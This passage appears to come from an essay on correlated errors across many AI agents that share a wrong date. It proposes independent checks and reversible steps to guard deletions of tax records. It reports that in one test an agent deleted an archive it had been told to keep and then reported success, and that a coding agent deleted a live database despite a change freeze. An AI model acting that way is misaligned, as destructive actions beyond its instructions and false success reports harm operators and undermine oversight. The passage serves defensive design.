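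Suppose 10,000 agents each take one date-dependent action a day. Normally, they err on 2% of actions and the check misses 5% of those errors, so 10 errors escape. But on one day in 1,000, the shared date is wrong, every agent errs, and the check misses every error, so 10,000 escape. The long-run average is about 20 escaped errors a day. Measuring the agents and the check separately and multiplying their average failure rates would predict about 11, and would not show that 10,000 errors can escape in one day.

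### A check against a clock and the live record

The final check should get its date and facts independently of the agent. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of systems, and lists shared prompts and search sources among the things that can destroy it. A human reviewer can also lose independence by reading the model's verdict before forming a view.

Operators can't rely on agents to stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions were to make an archive copy of one file, then permanently delete everything in a folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. Ghanem recounts a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The data survived only because the platform had saved a snapshot.

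Ordinary software can block an action before it takes effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this on 9,930 commands of the kind agents run. The checking software caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones, or 7% when it ignored one ambiguous type of option. The software wouldn't catch a wrong date, because a command to delete everything from before 1 October 2025 is valid whatever today's date is.

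Althoubi's second experiment is more relevant. When a file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, edits that gave line numbers silently damaged the wrong part 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the text they were replacing failed safely if the text didn't match exactly. An instruction to erase "the 1,200 oldest records" has the same weakness as an edit by line number, because software can always find 1,200 records to erase. An instruction that gives each record's number and expected creation date fails safely if a number and date don't match.

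For the tax records, a check could work as follows:

1. The agent submits the record's number and the proposed action, without calculating any dates.
2. Software reads two clocks that get the time from different sources, and stops if they disagree.
3. It reads the creation date and any legal hold from the live database, and gets the retention period from a table that gives the start and end date of each rule.
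4. It calculates the record's age and allows the deletion only if the record has passed the period now in force. If any information is missing, a person decides.

In the example, the slow clock would not match the second clock, so the software would stop the deletion. If both clocks were right, the software would apply the seven-year rule and block the deletion.

Related systems use parts of this design. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that reads a live database after an action and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". The reading changes nothing, so it is safe to repeat. When a coding agent acts on a stale record, *StateWise* (2026) corrects the record, has the agent plan again, and checks the new action before carrying it out. Neither paper tests wrong dates across many copies of a language model, and no such test seems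 to exist.

The check would add new shared inputs. If someone enters the wrong retention period in the table, every copy's deletions will follow it. If the slow clock also stamped the records, their creation dates could be wrong. And if the clocks disagree, the software will stop every deletion in the fleet, including the correct ones. That is also a shared failure, but the operator can fix the clock and resume. Erased records may be gone for good.

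The operator can limit the remaining risk by making the action reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that people can compensate for afterwards from those they can't. Moving records to a locked folder for 30 days before erasing them gives an auditor or customer time to notice a mistake. When an action can't wait for a check, the operator can limit the agent to a reversible step, such as suspending an account instead of deleting it.
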